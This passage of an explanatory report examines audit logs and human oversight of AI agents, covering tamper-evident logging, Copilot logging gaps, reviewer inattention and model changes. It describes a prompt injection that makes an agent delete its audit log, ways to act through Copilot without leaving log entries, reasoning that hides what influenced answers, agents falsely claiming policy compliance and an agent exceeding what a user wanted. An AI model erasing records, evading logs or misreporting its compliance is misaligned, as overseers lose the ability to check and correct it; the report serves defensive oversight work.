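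Shaw found the losses by keeping a separate list of every answer that clients received and comparing it with the chain. When the system wrote each decision to disk before answering, and refused the request if it couldn't, all 125,112 decisions that clients received were in the chain. That total comes from 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a crash, a full disk or a broken connection. All the tests ran on one laptop, with one type of fault at a time, and none simulated a power cut.

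Writing the record first also means that the log can show permission for actions the agent never carried out. In the same runs, 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second limit, and the chain contained another 287 for which the client got no answer. An agent that stops when it gets no timely answer would not have carried out those actions. To establish that an email went out, an investigator therefore needs the mail server's record as well as the approval.

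A chain protects a false entry just as well as a true one. If a colleague approved draft 2 from the reviewer's unlocked computer, the log will name the wrong person, and the chain will preserve that mistake. The chain also won't reveal an approval that the software never recorded, because all the codes will still match.

Whoever controls the whole log can rebuild it, as the forger did above with two new codes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, concedes this about PunkGo, a system that logs what agents do on a personal computer. PunkGo protects the log from the agents, but someone with full administrative access, usually the computer's owner, could stop the system, edit the stored entries and reconstruct everything that depends on them. The log could therefore help an owner find out what an agent did, but it would be less convincing in a dispute between the owner and somebody else. Zhang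 leaves the remedies, secure hardware and copies of the log's codes held elsewhere, to future work.

### How outside witnesses help

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that nobody can trust the organisation keeping the log. Each time the organisation adds an event, it must sign and publish a commitment, a code that fixes the whole log up to that point, as 32 did in the example. Whoever submitted the event immediately passes the commitment to outside auditors.

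An auditor can later demand two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that a particular event is still in the log, unaltered. An incremental proof shows that the log behind a newer commitment still contains, unchanged, every event that an older commitment covered.

In the email case, the company could have sent the code 32 to its external auditors at 10:05. If someone rewrote the log a month later, the company could not produce an incremental proof connecting the new version to 32. The auditors would need only the code, so they would not have to see customer B's address.

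With an ordinary hash chain, an auditor has to examine every entry between two commitments. Crosby and Wallach avoid this by arranging the codes in a tree. The software calculates a code for each entry, then one for each pair of entries, then one for each pair of pairs, until a single code at the top covers the whole log. To check the third of eight entries, an auditor needs that entry and three codes: the code of the fourth entry, the joint code of the first two and the joint code of the last four. The auditor uses these to recalculate the code at the top and compares it with the commitment.

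In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof that an event is in it. For a log of 80 million events, that proof needed about 3 kilobytes, while a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes. An auditor can therefore check individual entries often without handling much data.

The tree can also help protect privacy without giving up tamper evidence. Crosby and Wallach describe a way for the log's keeper to delete old events under an agreed rule and still prove that it deleted nothing else. The company with the travel agent could use this to delete passport numbers after a few weeks and show that it hadn't also deleted an embarrassing booking.

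But witnesses are useful only if they check the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log without frequent audits is not tamper-evident, because a keeper who knows that nobody will audit a commitment can tamper with the events it covers. At least one auditor must be honest, and the auditors must compare the commitments they receive, because a dishonest company could show one version of the log to a regulator and another to a customer.

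The most recent entries can be altered without detection until a commitment covers them and reaches a witness. Shaw's system signs these commitments periodically, which left up to several hundred events uncovered at a time. A witness can make it obvious that a company destroyed its log, which may be enough for a court or regulator to draw its own conclusions, but it can't prevent the destruction.

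### Why the recorder should be outside the agent

An agent that can write to its own log may also be able to damage it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. An attacker has hidden instructions in one of the comments, a technique called prompt injection. The model returns a database command that reads the list of users and then deletes a table named "audit_log". If nothing checks the command before it reaches the database, it could run and destroy the record of the attack.

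A faulty instruction or a badly written tool could do the same damage without any intention on the agent's part. Zhang's rule for PunkGo is to distrust the agent's behaviour but trust a separate program's record of it. That program should have its own access rights, and the agent should have no permission to edit or delete the record.

Aegis, Nian and colleagues' example of a tool that records at the time of action, largely follows this arrangement. Software attached to the agent intercepts each tool call and sends it to a separate gateway. The gateway scans the call for signs of an attack, applies the company's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a human. After that, it signs the record and adds it to a hash chain, which puts Aegis at the top of the four-level scale.

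Yuan and colleagues tested how well this worked:

- Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that they had compiled from known techniques.
- It wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack.
- Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A model call typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so a user would hardly notice.

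These figures make it hard to argue that recording every tool call is too slow. They are weaker evidence about security, because the developers tested their own tool against attacks they had selected, and Aegis looks for fixed patterns that a new attack might not match. At the same false-alarm rate, a company whose agents made 100,000 harmless calls a day would get about 1,200 false alarms daily. Yuan and colleagues measured blocking, false alarms and delay, but not whether the log survived tampering or a crash.

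Aegis also misses any action that doesn't pass through the software attached to the agent. If an agent can run commands and has the database password, it could start a program that contacts the database directly. The company can prevent this by giving the password only to the gateway. It can also check the database's own log for queries that are missing from the gateway's log.

A separate recorder can break down while the agent keeps running, so the company has to decide in advance whether the agent should then stop or continue. The system that Shaw tested allows either setting. If the agent continues, the software first writes a "gap marker", a record that the call ran without a decision. Stopping makes sense for an agent that pays suppliers, while a gap marker may be enough for one that summarises meetings. The default is to continue, so anyone who installs such a product for payments needs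 to check the setting.

When Shaw shut down parts of this system, no agent set to stop in that situation ran a call without recorded permission. The arrangement also slows the system. On the laptop, writing the record took almost half of the server's time per decision, and the system handled about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation before delays became noticeable. That rate is ample for an agent that answers 500 customers a day but might not be for a company running thousands of agents at once.

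### Two Microsoft products with missing entries

Commercial products can leave gaps in their logs even without an attack or a crash. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarise a company's files. When it opens a file for an employee, the company's audit log normally shows this. In July 2025 Zack Korman, a researcher at the security training company Pistachio, noticed that some entries were missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that an employee only had to ask for a summary that didn't include a link to the file. Copilot then produced the summary, but the log didn't show that it had opened the file.

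An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files without leaving a trace. It could also happen by accident. Korman came across it while testing a product that relied on the log. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft reportedly rated the problem "important" and fixed it on 17 August, but chose not to notify customers. The problem was at least a year old by then. Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had described the faulty logging at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*.

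A company that used Copilot during that year may therefore have an incomplete log and no reason to suspect it. If an investigator finds no record that an employee opened a file through Copilot, this is only weak evidence that the employee didn't.

Weeks after Korman's report, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found a similar gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, lists four kinds of change to an agent that Microsoft's documentation said it would log but that left no entry:

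- removing the requirement to log in;
- switching off the detailed log of the agent's conversations;
- sharing the agent with other staff;
- publishing a new version.

Someone with permission to edit an agent could have combined these by opening it to anonymous users, turning off its conversation log, publishing it, and then, from outside the company, extracting internal data. The administrative log would have shown none of the changes, and the conversations would not have been recorded.

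Microsoft repaired the logging in early October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that all four changes now left entries. In November, the entries for changes to the login requirement and to the conversation log were missing again, at least some of the time. Those are probably the two an investigator would most want to see. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem, while Knowles reported that it continued.

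A hash chain would not have exposed either gap, because the missing entries were never written. Korman and Datadog both found the problem by doing something that should have been logged and then checking the log. A deployer can do the same by having a test agent open a marked file, change a setting and send an email, and then looking for all three in the log. Datadog waited 24 hours before concluding that entries were missing, since some arrive late. The second Copilot Studio gap is a reason to repeat the test regularly, especially after the supplier updates the product.

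### The agent's own account of its work

A log may also contain the agent's own description of what it did. This description can leave things out, though a busy manager may be tempted to rely on it because it is easy to read. In the email case, the service agent might finish with the message "I've replied to customer A about the parcel." That is true, but it omits that a policy check blocked the first draft for containing a card number. The entries from the policy check and the mail server come from other systems, so they don't depend on what the model includes in its message.

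Many models also produce reasoning, a text in which they work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested whether this text reveals what influenced the answer. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in about 39%.

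Both models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the method still shows how to treat such text as evidence. If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention an instruction hidden in a customer's message, investigators can't conclude that the instruction had no effect.

A company should therefore keep the agent's statements separate from the records of its actions, and label them as statements. Hash chains and signatures can prove that an agent produced a particular sentence at 10:04:42, but not that the sentence is true. Where a statement can be compared with a tool's result, a program could check it automatically, for example by flagging any task that an agent describes as complete although its last tool call failed.

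### What investigators can recover without a log

Sometimes only the agents' finished text survives, for example after an employee copies it into a report or the company deletes the log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, a way to identify which agent wrote which part of such a text.

Each agent has a secret key. A language model generates text in tokens (words or parts of words) and usually has several plausible ones to choose from. The key makes some choices slightly more likely than others, in a pattern that a reader won't notice. An auditor with a list of all the keys can later calculate which agent's pattern best fits each short stretch of the text. A lasting change in the best fit suggests that another agent took over.

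In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two general-purpose language models given the same text without keys got less than a third right. The hidden patterns had no significant effect on how well a small model solved arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

Finding out which agent made a mistake is harder. In a separate test on different conversations, the researchers used three procedures to identify the agent responsible for a failure. With the agents' names in place, the procedures picked the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases. When the researchers removed the names and used the hidden patterns to restore them, the procedures were right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases. Without the patterns, they were right in at most about 4%.

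The method therefore recovers some information from almost none, but it would blame the wrong agent, or no agent, in more than three cases out of four. It helped little in finding the step where things went wrong, which the procedures identified in 4% to 15% of cases. An engineer might use such a result to decide where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which supplier should pay for the damage, let alone which employee to discipline.

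Companies have to prepare for this method, because the patterns must be in the text from the start. Heavy rewriting gradually removes them, and the researchers did not test what happens when someone tries to erase or forge them. The patterns also identify only which agent wrote the words. In the email to customer A, they would point to the service agent, which wrote both drafts, and not to the records agent, whose search had exposed customer B's address.

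For that search, investigators would have to look for traces in other systems, such as the database's own query log.

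## Can a person oversee agents by reading their logs?

Even if a log is reliable, someone has to find what matters in it in time to act. How much time they have depends on whether they are approving an action beforehand, watching for trouble while an agent runs, or looking for the cause of a failure afterwards.

| Task | What the person needs to know | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | What the action will do, whom it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and what the user asked for | Seconds or minutes, while the agent waits |
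| Spotting trouble during a run | Where behaviour departs from the rules or from what is normal, across many agents at once | Less time than the damage takes |
| Finding the cause | The whole trace, the agent's configuration and the records of other systems | Hours or days |

In the email case, the reviewer needed to know that draft 2 contained customer B's address before approving it. Someone watching the agents could have stopped the email only if an alert had reached them within about two and a half minutes of the search that exposed the address. An investigator could spend all of the next morning tracing the address back to that search. Only an approval step or tighter access would help against damage as fast as the PocketOS deletion. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint that appears after a payment or a message "records consent too late", so the approval has to come before the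 action.

### How much one person can read

If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to read each log entry, reading a day's entries would take about 833 hours. The company would need more than 100 people to read logs full time.

A random 1% sample contains 1,000 actions, which one person can read in a little over 8 hours. If a fault occurs 100 times that day, the sample has a 99% chance of leaving out any particular instance, so:

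chance of including at least one instance = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the fault continues at the same rate for a week and someone reads a sample every day, the chance rises to 99.9%. But a fault that occurs only once has a 1% chance of being in that day's sample. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to learn about an agent's common mistakes, but it will probably miss a rare disaster. A company that fears one very large wrong payment should have someone check every payment above a certain amount and sample the rest.

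The 63% chance of finding the fault that day also depends on the reader recognising it whenever it appears. If they recognise only half the instances they read, the chance drops to 39%. Faults are harder to recognise in isolated actions, because "sends draft 2 to A" looks ordinary without the search that came before it. Drawing whole traces at random would be better, because the reader could see how each task developed. If each task has ten actions, 100 traces take as long to read as 1,000 separate actions.

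### How often people catch a bad request

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask a developer for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

To find out how people respond to an unsafe permission request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

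Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an AI reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on somebody else's code and had little to lose, which probably matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and all four used experts on tasks from their own field. A developer protecting their own company's database may well do better than 13.6%. The decline during a session is still a warning, because people who approve requests for a living see far more than 50.

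Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may think harder about plans or have more opinions about them. Either way, a developer who reads the plan can correct the agent's direction before it produces dozens of commands.

People outside the software industry face similar requests when an assistant handles their email or travel. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 such people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. Yan compared three arrangements:

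- People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the requests that went too far.
- People who decided only on the actions that an AI reviewer passed to them approved 46.1%.
- People who wrote their own rules in advance, and decided only where a rule was "ask", approved 66.8%.

The last result is surprising because writing rules should give people more control, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was running. Yan compared complete designs, so the comparison doesn't show which feature caused the difference. Some later participants were also all assigned to the group that wrote rules, which makes the comparison less reliable. Not every approval was a mistake. All 31 people in that group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight allowed it, and many travellers would welcome such a call. But participants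 in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so an overseer's sense of control is poor evidence of actual control.

Confidence is equally unreliable when people check finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and, after seeing how their solutions had done, 51% in the second. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

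Some tasks contained an obvious failure instead. Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. The samples are small, but a visible mistake seems to make people careful only briefly.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse over months and years, because people who leave the work to agents lose the skills they need to check it. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older forms of automation and from people's own reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, all of which a company can change.

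### Whether a clearer log helps

One remedy is to make the log easier to read. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs or raw data. One of its examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. When CodeBuddy proposes a complex command to back up a database, it explains in plain language where the copy will go and that the original will not change.

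Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington tested how much such improvements help in three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). They began with the agent's existing display, which lists every step. Participants found it long and repetitive, and they missed small but important errors. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart contained two.

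The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

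In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered multiple-choice questions about a coding agent's traces, some shown as the agent's ordinary text output and others as diagrams. They got 95% right with the diagrams, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% right with the text, taking almost 100 seconds. These results are more encouraging than those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, probably because each question directed people to something specific, such as where an error had occurred, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had to decide whether anything was wrong at all. A better display may therefore help an investigator who already knows that a task failed more than an overseer who doesn't know whether it did.

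### Finding the step that went wrong

Finding out why an agent failed is slow, even when the investigator already knows that the task failed. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, collected 170 failed runs and marked in each one the first failure from which the agent did not recover. This took 20 to 24 minutes per run on average, or 62.5 hours in all. At that speed, a company with 100 failed tasks a day would need about 37 hours of expert work daily to explain them.

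People also disagree about where a task went wrong. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators judging whether a run had succeeded reached 0.77 to 0.88. When trained annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) marked which steps of a long trace were errors, agreement was only 0.54. Barke and colleagues' three annotators reached 0.89 on a sample of 30 runs, using guidelines they had refined together, so careful definitions seem to help.

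The answer can depend on the definition. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. In the email case, that step is the search of the whole street, even though the service agent or the reviewer could still have prevented the disclosure later. An engineer can use the earliest step to decide what to repair first, but it doesn't determine who should answer for the result.

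Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failures and tested whether language models could name the agent responsible for a failure and the exact step where it went wrong. In 2025, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from 2026 on the same kind of traces.

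Another benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), requires a model to find every error in a trace and identify its type. Scores fell as traces got longer. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), by Madvil, Dym and colleagues at the AI testing company Deepchecks, compared a model that read the whole trace at once with the same model checking each step separately and then the run as a whole.

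| Test and model | What counts as correct | Shorter traces | Longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | Exact faulty step | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| AgentRx, GPT-5 with extra checks (Barke and colleagues) | First failure without recovery | 82.5% | 36.4% |
| TRAIL, GPT-5.4 reading the whole trace (Madvil and colleagues) | Place and type of error | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| TRAIL, GPT-5.4 checking each step (Madvil and colleagues) | Place and type of error | 61.6% | 63.8% |

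The rows aren't comparable. The short AgentRx runs had a median of three steps, so a random guess would often be right. The TRAIL figures are the share of the model's reported errors that matched an error marked by humans. They don't measure how many errors the model missed, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

Checking step by step does not always help this much. In *DeFA* (2026), an AI judge that checked the Who&When traces this way found the exact step in only 22% to 27% of cases. It came within three steps about 60% of the time, which is still useful if a person then reads that part of the trace.

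An AI judge can also mistake a symptom for the cause. In one of Barke and colleagues' runs, the agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and based the rest of its plan on that error. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the run, and the AI judge identified the filter as the cause. An investigator who accepted that diagnosis might have loosened a safeguard that was working. Barke and colleagues' cheaper method costs about 18 cents per run, so a company can afford to use it on every failure, but a person should check the diagnosis before anyone acts on it.

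### Sorting the log before a person reads it

Since nobody can read everything, software has to select what people see. The simplest method is an alert with a fixed threshold. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as unauthorised access attempts or repeated tool call failures. In the email case, the company could have set an alert for any search that returned more than one customer's records. Such rules are easy to check and explain, but someone has to think of them beforehand, and too low a threshold will produce more alerts than anyone can read.

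Anomaly detection compares an agent's behaviour with its own past or with that of similar agents. If a records agent normally reads two or three records per task and then reads 400, the software flags the task even though nobody wrote a rule about it. It can miss a fault that has been there from the start, because that fault looks normal. If the records agent had always searched the whole street, the search that exposed customer B's address would not have stood out.

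An AI reviewer can judge cases that are hard to define in a rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer with two stages. A fast filter looks at each potentially risky action and flags anything doubtful. The model then reasons at more length about those flagged actions and decides which to block. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the filter missed 6.6% and the complete system missed 17%.

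Suppose a company used a reviewer with those error rates to check 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them faulty, and alert a person to any it flagged. The reviewer would catch 83 of the faults and raise about 400 false alarms. At 30 seconds each, a person could check the 483 alerts in about four hours, compared with 833 hours for all the actions. But about five out of six alerts would be false, and someone who keeps dismissing false alarms may start to dismiss real ones too. Anthropic avoids much of this by returning a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds another way. The agent stops for a person's input only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

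### When the AI reviewer has the same blind spot

A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. If each misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% will get past both. If the second is a copy of the first with the same instructions, it may miss exactly the same faults, in which case 10% will still get through.

The same applies to an agent and its reviewer. If the model behind the service agent doesn't recognise that an address belongs to another customer, a reviewer built on the same model may well miss it in the draft too. A committee of AI reviewers isn't necessarily safer. *POIROT* (2026), in which agents vote on which part of their own system caused a failure, describes a condition in which the voters herd towards a shared answer. When that happens, their agreement adds little evidence. Public descriptions of agents are rarely clear about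 the independence of whatever checks the agent's work. Only 4 of the 63 sources in Shi and DiFranzo's survey were.

Using another company's model as the reviewer may help, though models trained on similar data can share weaknesses. Another approach is to give the reviewer less information than the agent has. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the reviewer's judgment of a dangerous action, and neither can instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

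In the email case, though, such a reviewer would have access to draft 2 but not to the search result that showed whose address it contained. To detect the mistake, it would have to pick up on the fact that the earlier query covered a whole street. A fixed rule that compares every address in a draft with the customer's record would catch the mistake without relying on a model's judgement.

Anthropic also found that when its reviewer missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the agent tried to overwrite the shared history of the code. Asking the user is a good use of human attention in such cases, because the user could explain what they meant in a few seconds, while more reasoning by another model might not settle it.

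The test with 1,053 testers shows how a company can measure such overlaps. The AI reviewer blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it allowed, the human testers stopped 6. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of blocked commands only to 89.6%, and would have interrupted everyone. The test used obviously dangerous commands, which an AI reviewer is well suited to catch, so the company would need a separate test for mistakes that a reviewer must know its customers to recognize.

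### What override rates and response times can tell a manager

IMDA advises organisations to audit their human reviewers regularly. It suggests tracking the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, because a low rate may mean they approve everything automatically. It also suggests tracking response times, because very quick decisions may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. Finally, it suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's.

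The override rate combines two unknown quantities. If reviewers never reject a sound action:

override rate = share of actions that are faulty × share of faults that the reviewer catches

Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 emails drafted by an agent and reject 10, an override rate of 1%. The first reviewer's agent made mistakes in 10 drafts, and the reviewer caught them all. The second reviewer's agent made mistakes in 100 drafts, and the reviewer caught 10 and let the other 90 go out. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two cases apart. A high rate is also ambiguous, since it could come from a bad agent or from a reviewer who likes to rewrite sentences.

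Some evidence links longer response times to better review. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. But someone who finds a defect then has to fix it, which may explain part of the extra time. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action took about 8 seconds per decision, yet still refused most of the requests that went too far. A reviewer may decide quickly because they are an expert looking at a routine case, or slowly because they left their desk. If the company sets a minimum time, reviewers can simply wait before they click.

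A reviewer whose decisions differ from most others' may be the only one paying attention. In Anthropic's test, about 86% of testers approved the dangerous command, so software that flags unusual reviewers would have flagged those who refused it.

### Planting known faults

A company can separate a good agent from an inattentive reviewer by adding faults to which it already knows the answer. It might copy a genuine draft, insert another customer's address, and place the draft in the reviewer's queue at an unpredictable time. The software must be unable to send it, whatever the reviewer decides. The company then calculates:

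catch rate = planted faults caught ÷ planted faults shown

Suppose the two reviewers with the same override rate each see 20 planted faults, and one catches 18 while the other catches 2. The manager can infer that the first reviewer's low override rate probably reflects a good agent. The second reviewer catches only 10% of faults, so if they override 1% of genuine drafts, their agent probably gets about 10% of those drafts wrong.

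Twenty faults are enough to tell these two apart, but not to rank reviewers precisely. Someone who catches 18 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Adding harmless but unusual drafts would show whether a reviewer scores well by rejecting anything unfamiliar.

The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task, so a company that plants only easy faults will overestimate how many real ones its reviewers catch. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs built with a method that could produce better test faults. The method is to put a known error into a successful run and keep the run only if the error makes it fail. A company could do the same with its own traces, and use them to test its AI reviewers and investigators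 as well as the people who approve actions.

Planted faults take up reviewers' time, and staff may feel that their employer is trying to trick them, so the company should tell them in advance that it runs such tests. It should also keep a protected list of the planted faults and label them after each test, so that a later investigator doesn't mistake one for a real event. Occasional tests won't keep people alert if their attention fades as quickly as it did after the visible failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

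If one reviewer misses far more planted faults than colleagues with the same workload, training may help. If almost everyone misses the faults, the cause is more likely to be the number of requests or the way the screen presents them, and disciplining one reviewer would only make that person a scapegoat. A company that finds the decline Anthropic saw after 50 requests could send reviewers fewer requests, or rotate staff as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, then plant more faults to see whether the catch rate improves.

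## How do logs help people review an agent when its model changes?

Overseers learn an agent's usual mistakes by watching it, and the accountable person approves it after seeing test results. Their knowledge applies to one configuration of the agent, which includes its model version, instructions, tools, permissions and anything else that determines how it behaves. If the supplier replaces the model, the agent keeps the same name and job, but the accountable person has to answer for an agent that nobody at the company has tested.

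### Why an approval goes out of date

Models change often. Developers released more than 20 frontier models (the most capable at the time) and hundreds of smaller variants between late 2025, when Mills began the review of AI in retail finance, and July 2026, when the review was published.

A company that switches models typically loads the agent's existing instructions, memory and rules onto the new model and expects the agent to behave as before. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this assumption with three models in 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields. Some of the switches significantly changed how the agent behaved. The same instructions, memory and rules greatly improved one model's compliance but had a negligible effect on the other two. All three models produced statements that they complied fully with the policy, so a company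 can't tell whether an agent complies by asking it.

Behaviour can also change between versions of a model from the same supplier. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined how several Claude models handled doctests, which are short tests written into the documentation of Python code. Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them. A manager who had approved a coding agent built on Haiku 3 would have had no particular reason to check for missing tests after an upgrade to Haiku 3.5.

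A new model can score higher on average and still fail tasks that the old model got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls each such failure a "negative flip". If the old model gets 900 of 1,000 tasks right and the new one gets 930, the new model may have gained 60 tasks and lost 30. The researchers found no signal that predicted these flips everywhere, so a company has to test the new model on its own tasks.

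How much a model change worsens results can depend a lot on the instructions the model is given. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared model versions at judging whether a document answers a search query, using human judgements as the standard. With one set of instructions, only 2.3% of judgements got worse between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. With another set, the rates were much higher for nearly every family of models. A supplier's general figures are therefore a poor guide to how a new model will perform with a particular company's instructions.

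An approval can also go out of date when the model and the rest of the software stay the same, because documents the agent relies on can expire. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in one of IMDA's case studies, has an agent that fills in security questionnaires. Early in development, the agent tended to give inaccurate answers when the document collection held several versions of the same document, some of them expired.

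### Two models withdrawn in one evening

Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

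The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but argued that the finding was too minor to justify a recall. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Mythos 5 was then available again only to some US organisations.

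A company with agents on Fable 5 got no notice. It could stop them or move them to another model that evening, since Anthropic's other models still worked. Unless the company had already tested a substitute, moving them meant using a configuration that nobody had approved. Few companies probably came to depend on Fable 5 in three days, but a similar order against a model on sale for a year would be far more disruptive. It is also hard to predict which models are at risk. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes US policy as a licensing system in practice and notes that the administration has not published the framework behind it.

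Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had added to block the technique that Amazon found. When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. An agent that ran on "Fable 5" in both early June and July might therefore have got more of its answers from Opus 4.8 in July.

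*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results on a set of difficult agent tasks, some of which Fable 5's safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on the diverted tasks, and 22.0% overall, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap. But if the log recorded only "Fable 5" for every task, reviewers couldn't separate the two groups to investigate the difference.

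A deployer can't log a change that the supplier conceals. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison describes a policy under which Fable 5 would be less effective on some requests about developing advanced AI, and users would not be told. After an outcry, Anthropic said it would make the reduced effectiveness visible.

### Retirement dates and fixed versions

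Providers give more warning before withdrawing most models. The notice periods come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a similar page from OpenAI, and the *Model Support Policy* of DigitalOcean, a cloud company that gives customers access to other developers' models.

| Supplier | Kind of model | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publicly released | At least 60 days |
| OpenAI | Generally available | At least 6 months |
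| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months |
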